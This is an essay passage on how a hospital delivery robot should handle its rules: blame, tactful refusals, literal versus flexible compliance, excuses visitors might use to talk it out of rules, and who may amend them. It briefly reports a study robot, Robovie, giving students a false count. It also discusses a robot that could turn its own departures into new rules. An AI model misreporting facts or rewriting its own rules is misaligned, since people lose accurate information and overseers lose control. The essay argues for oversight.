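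People who meet a robot in person can also hold it responsible. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which 40 students did a scavenger hunt for a $20 prize. A robot called Robovie then gave them a false count of the items they had found, which cost them the prize. Most of them argued with it, and about 65% considered it at least somewhat morally accountable. They considered it less responsible than a person would be but more responsible than a vending machine.

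*An Explorative Comparison* also describes an experiment in which participants who did not already know the dilemma blamed a robot more when it expressed uncertainty. A robot that announced "this may be an evacuation" might therefore attract more blame than one that sounded sure. It should probably admit its uncertainty anyway, because a nurse who hears the doubt can correct the robot.

### How to word a refusal

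Sometimes the robot has to refuse a request, and its wording affects how people take the refusal. In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams tested this with 58 Americans recruited online, who watched videos of a Pepper robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot refuses with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or with a rebuke that calls the request wrong.

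Each participant watched all four combinations and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence by how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under its rival. A factor below about 3 is weak evidence.

| Request | Answered with a question | Answered with a rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | Harshness about right (1.4) | Far too harsh (over 88,000), and the robot became less likeable (96) |
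| A look in the wallet | Possibly not harsh enough (2.7), with no clear loss of likeability | Harshness about right (3.0) |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that a refusal should be as severe as the request, and that a robot in doubt should choose the gentler wording. Gentler wording did little moral harm in their study, because participants' views of how wrong each request was, and of whether the robot could permissibly comply, depended on the request, not the reply.

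The study is small, and its participants watched a video rather than being rebuked themselves. They had also seen the other versions, which makes differences in tone easier to notice. Before any refusal, they rated the robot as both too polite and too direct, at about 60 on scales where 50 was ideal, so the politeness scores are hard to interpret.

An evacuation also changes what counts as tactful. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to back up when a patient is behind it. If the robot replies, "Are you sure I should back up?", it is being polite, but she could mistake this for a real question and say yes. "I can't back up, someone is behind me" doesn't rebuke her and tells her what she needs to know. Robots that refuse orders for safety reasons will usually have a fact like this to report, and reporting it seems better than using either of the tested wordings.

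### The case for keeping to the letter

A hospital could reasonably decide that all this demands too much of a delivery robot, and buy one that always follows its rule literally. The hospital would then know where the robot would be in any crowd. No one would need to hear or interpret a warning, which is an advantage in a noisy corridor. The players who had to agree on a verdict without talking gained the same advantage by falling back on the text of the rule.

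But the robot is predictable only to people who know its rule. A visitor who has never seen it will probably expect it to get out of the way of a crowd, and would be surprised if it followed its rule literally instead. The argument from predictability is strongest on a ward with a stable staff and few visitors.

Engineers are likely to be most persuaded by the argument that a fixed rule is far easier to test than a robot's judgement. A technician can check a one-metre threshold in an afternoon by placing a dummy at various distances. To be 95% confident that a robot wrongly departs from its rule in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a wrong departure. Those encounters would also have to resemble the ones the robot will meet, and nobody can arrange that for unforeseen circumstances.

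Such tests are inadequate if they cover only the robot's behaviour up to the threshold, because a robot can pass every one of them and then block a fire door. If the only departure that the designers allow is creeping slowly to the nearest wall, technicians can test that movement as thoroughly as the stop, and they need to know much less about how well the robot judges when to make it. This approach works in the corridor, but it would not work for a car at speed, which has no equally harmless alternative.

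A robot that follows its rules literally also seems to make responsibility clear. If it followed a rule and somebody was hurt, the hospital knows whose rule it was. If it departed from the rule because a model inferred a different purpose, the designers, the people who trained the model and the ward staff can each blame the others. People may also direct some of their blame at the robot, as the students in the Robovie study did, but a robot can't pay compensation or change its design.

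Clear responsibility for a bad rule is worth having, but it doesn't make the rule any better. The responsibility also falls on the people who wrote the rule, who can't easily claim that they never expected an evacuation. When a robot is allowed to depart from rules, responsibility is hard to assign mostly because evidence is lacking, and a good record would help. After each departure, the record should contain the rule, the facts as the software registered them, the reason for departing, the warning given and the name of anyone who approved it. The record should also cover long stops in awkward places. Otherwise the hospital will investigate every departure and never learn how often obedience did harm.

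### Talking a robot out of its rules

The remaining argument for robots that follow rules literally is that nobody can persuade them to make an exception. Sykes and Matza, the criminologists whom Arnold and Scheutz cite, listed five kinds of excuse, and a visitor could use any of them to try to get the medicines the robot was carrying.

| Technique | What the visitor might tell the robot |
|---|---|
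| Denying responsibility | "The nurse sent me to get them" |
| Denying the injury | "It's one box, nobody will go without" |
| Denying that there is a victim | "After how this ward treated my mother, they deserve it" |
| Condemning the critics | "The staff break this rule every day" |
| Appealing to a higher loyalty | "My mother is in pain and needs them now" |

The last excuse is the most dangerous for a robot that looks for the purpose behind its rules, because the medicines are meant to relieve pain. Understanding purposes better gives such a robot more reasons to believe a false but plausible story. None of the five excuses would work on a robot that opens its drawer only for a staff badge.

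Some of these claims are easy to check, however. The robot can ask the nurse whether she sent anyone. If it departs from a norm only on facts it can confirm for itself, such as an alarm or a crowd that has not moved for two minutes, it is hard to deceive with a made-up story. The hospital can also set how strict the robot is according to what an impostor would gain. Someone who lies to get the robot moved to a wall gains almost nothing, so the robot can take people's word about that and still insist on a badge for the drawer.

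A robot that follows rules literally can also be exploited, even without being told a story. Anyone who has noticed the one-metre rule can keep the robot from moving for as long as they like by standing next to it.

### Rules with no apparent point

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that even a rule that does nothing useful may be worth keeping. They call a rule "silly" if nobody benefits directly when others follow it, though it may mean a great deal to the group. For example, men of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, smoke the feathers of their arrows and keep the arrows warm, though neither seems to make them fly better. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of the arrows. The one man who makes his arrows differently is mocked for it, and he alone does not socialise with the rest of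 the village. A robot that learned to make arrows but left out the smoking and warming would break the group's norms.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a computer simulation to show what such rules could do for a group. Members meet in pairs, with one acting as a bystander, and a third party breaks a rule unless the bystander punishes violations. When the rule is important, the other member gains a point if it is upheld and loses one if it is broken, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the true share of punishers, so they estimate it from what they see. Anyone who leaves does not come back.

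Suppose 60% of a group are punishers, which makes membership worthwhile, but something has shaken everyone's confidence. In the simulation, a shaken member starts with an estimate of 60%, but gives it only as much weight as two observations. If the first three bystanders she meets are not punishers, which happens about 6% of the time, her estimate drops to 24% and she has good reason to leave, even though membership is still worthwhile. A member whose estimate rested on 50 observations would drop only to about 57% after the same three encounters. Silly rules help because they give the shaken member many more chances to see whether people enforce rules, and she loses nothing when a silly rule goes unenforced.

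In the simulation, about 75% of the groups in which nine out of ten interactions concerned silly rules survived the shock, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which helped their members because staying made them worse off. But both benefits required that upholding the silly rules be only a small burden. When members were already sure of one another, the extra rules were a burden with no benefit, and groups with many such rules were more likely to collapse.

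A hospital might have a rule that everyone keeps to the left, even in an empty corridor at night. A robot that broke this rule would hurt nobody, but the night staff might see one fewer sign that people there follow rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open whether robots have this effect on people, and we can't find out from a simulation. Their argument favours literal compliance only while the burden of complying is small. They say that when following every rule becomes very burdensome, an AI system should give up the silly ones first, so in an evacuation the robot should ignore the keep-left rule.

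### Robots that preserve bad norms

Some philosophers of technology raise a different objection, which applies to flexible and literal robots alike. They deny that a group's norms are a good guide to how a robot ought to behave. People learn from norms what others expect of them, and those expectations can be unfair or out of date.

A robot that learned by watching a ward might find that porters wait for doctors at the lift but not for cleaners, and begin to do the same. The staff might all say they disapprove of this but carry on out of habit. Or they might disapprove in private while each assumes the others are content, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The robot would then make matters worse, because each time it waited for a doctor it would add to the evidence that the norm had general support. Asking staff to vote on the robot's norms might not help, because a majority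 can outvote the few people a norm harms.

Norms can also change faster than a robot's software is updated. In early 2020, people across Europe stopped shaking hands within a few weeks. A robot that went on offering its hand would have been following a norm that had become dangerous. But a robot that changes its norms whenever it sees people behave differently could drop good norms, because it can't tell just by watching whether the first person to depart from a norm is breaking a good one or abandoning a bad one.

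People can at least challenge written norms. A cleaner, for example, can object to a line that reads "give way to doctors". The philosophers' objection is also a reason to consult the people who are likely to be overlooked, and to do so before the robot arrives. Wheelchair users in Pittsburgh could probably have explained why a robot shouldn't wait on a kerb ramp.

### Teaching the robot a better rule

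The quickest way to correct a robot is to tell it what to do. Malle, Bello and Scheutz treat instruction as one way an artificial agent could acquire norms. Instruction suits rare events particularly well, because the robot might have to watch dozens of evacuations to learn where to stand, but a nurse can tell it in one sentence: "When people are leaving, wait in the bay."

Her sentence is ambiguous. She may mean this evacuation or all of them, and "people are leaving" could also describe the end of visiting hours. The ladder is useful because the robot can state its interpretation before storing it: "Whenever the alarm sounds, I should go to the nearest bay. Is that right?" She can then point out that a gas leak might not set off the alarm. If she is too busy to answer, the robot should apply the instruction to this evacuation and ask about the general rule later.

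Van Riemsdijk and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious version, in which electronic partners adapt during use to the norms of the people they support, including in circumstances the designers did not foresee. This fits the corridor problem closely, since the people there know things that the rule's writers did not. But the robot's rules could then differ from one day to the next. The porter on the next shift did not hear the nurse's instruction, so to her the robot would seem to have broken its rule.

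### Who may amend a rule?

Suspending a norm for one emergency needs much less authority than changing it permanently. The person on the spot has the best view of the emergency, but she has seen only one case and has no time to think about others. The hospital could divide the authority as follows.

| Who | What they may change | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in the corridor | Send the robot to the nearest wall | Until the crowd has gone |
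| Ward staff | Suspend the stop rule for a slow move that they are watching | That one move |
| The hospital's safety manager | Reword the rule or add an exception | Until the next review |
| The manufacturer | Raise the limits on speed and force | Until it certifies another version |

The table deliberately omits the robot because, if it could turn its own successful departures into new rules, it would repeat the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described. The robot can still record a departure and suggest a rule change, and the safety manager can then look for the harm that the old rule was preventing.

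She should also consult people who have had to share the corridor with the robot, not only those who run it. The porters will know where it gets in the way, and patients who use wheelchairs or can't hear its warnings may know of problems the porters have never had. Once she has settled on new wording, the change should take effect only after every shift has been told about it and has seen the robot follow the new rule. Otherwise, people will first learn of the rule when the robot moves next to them.
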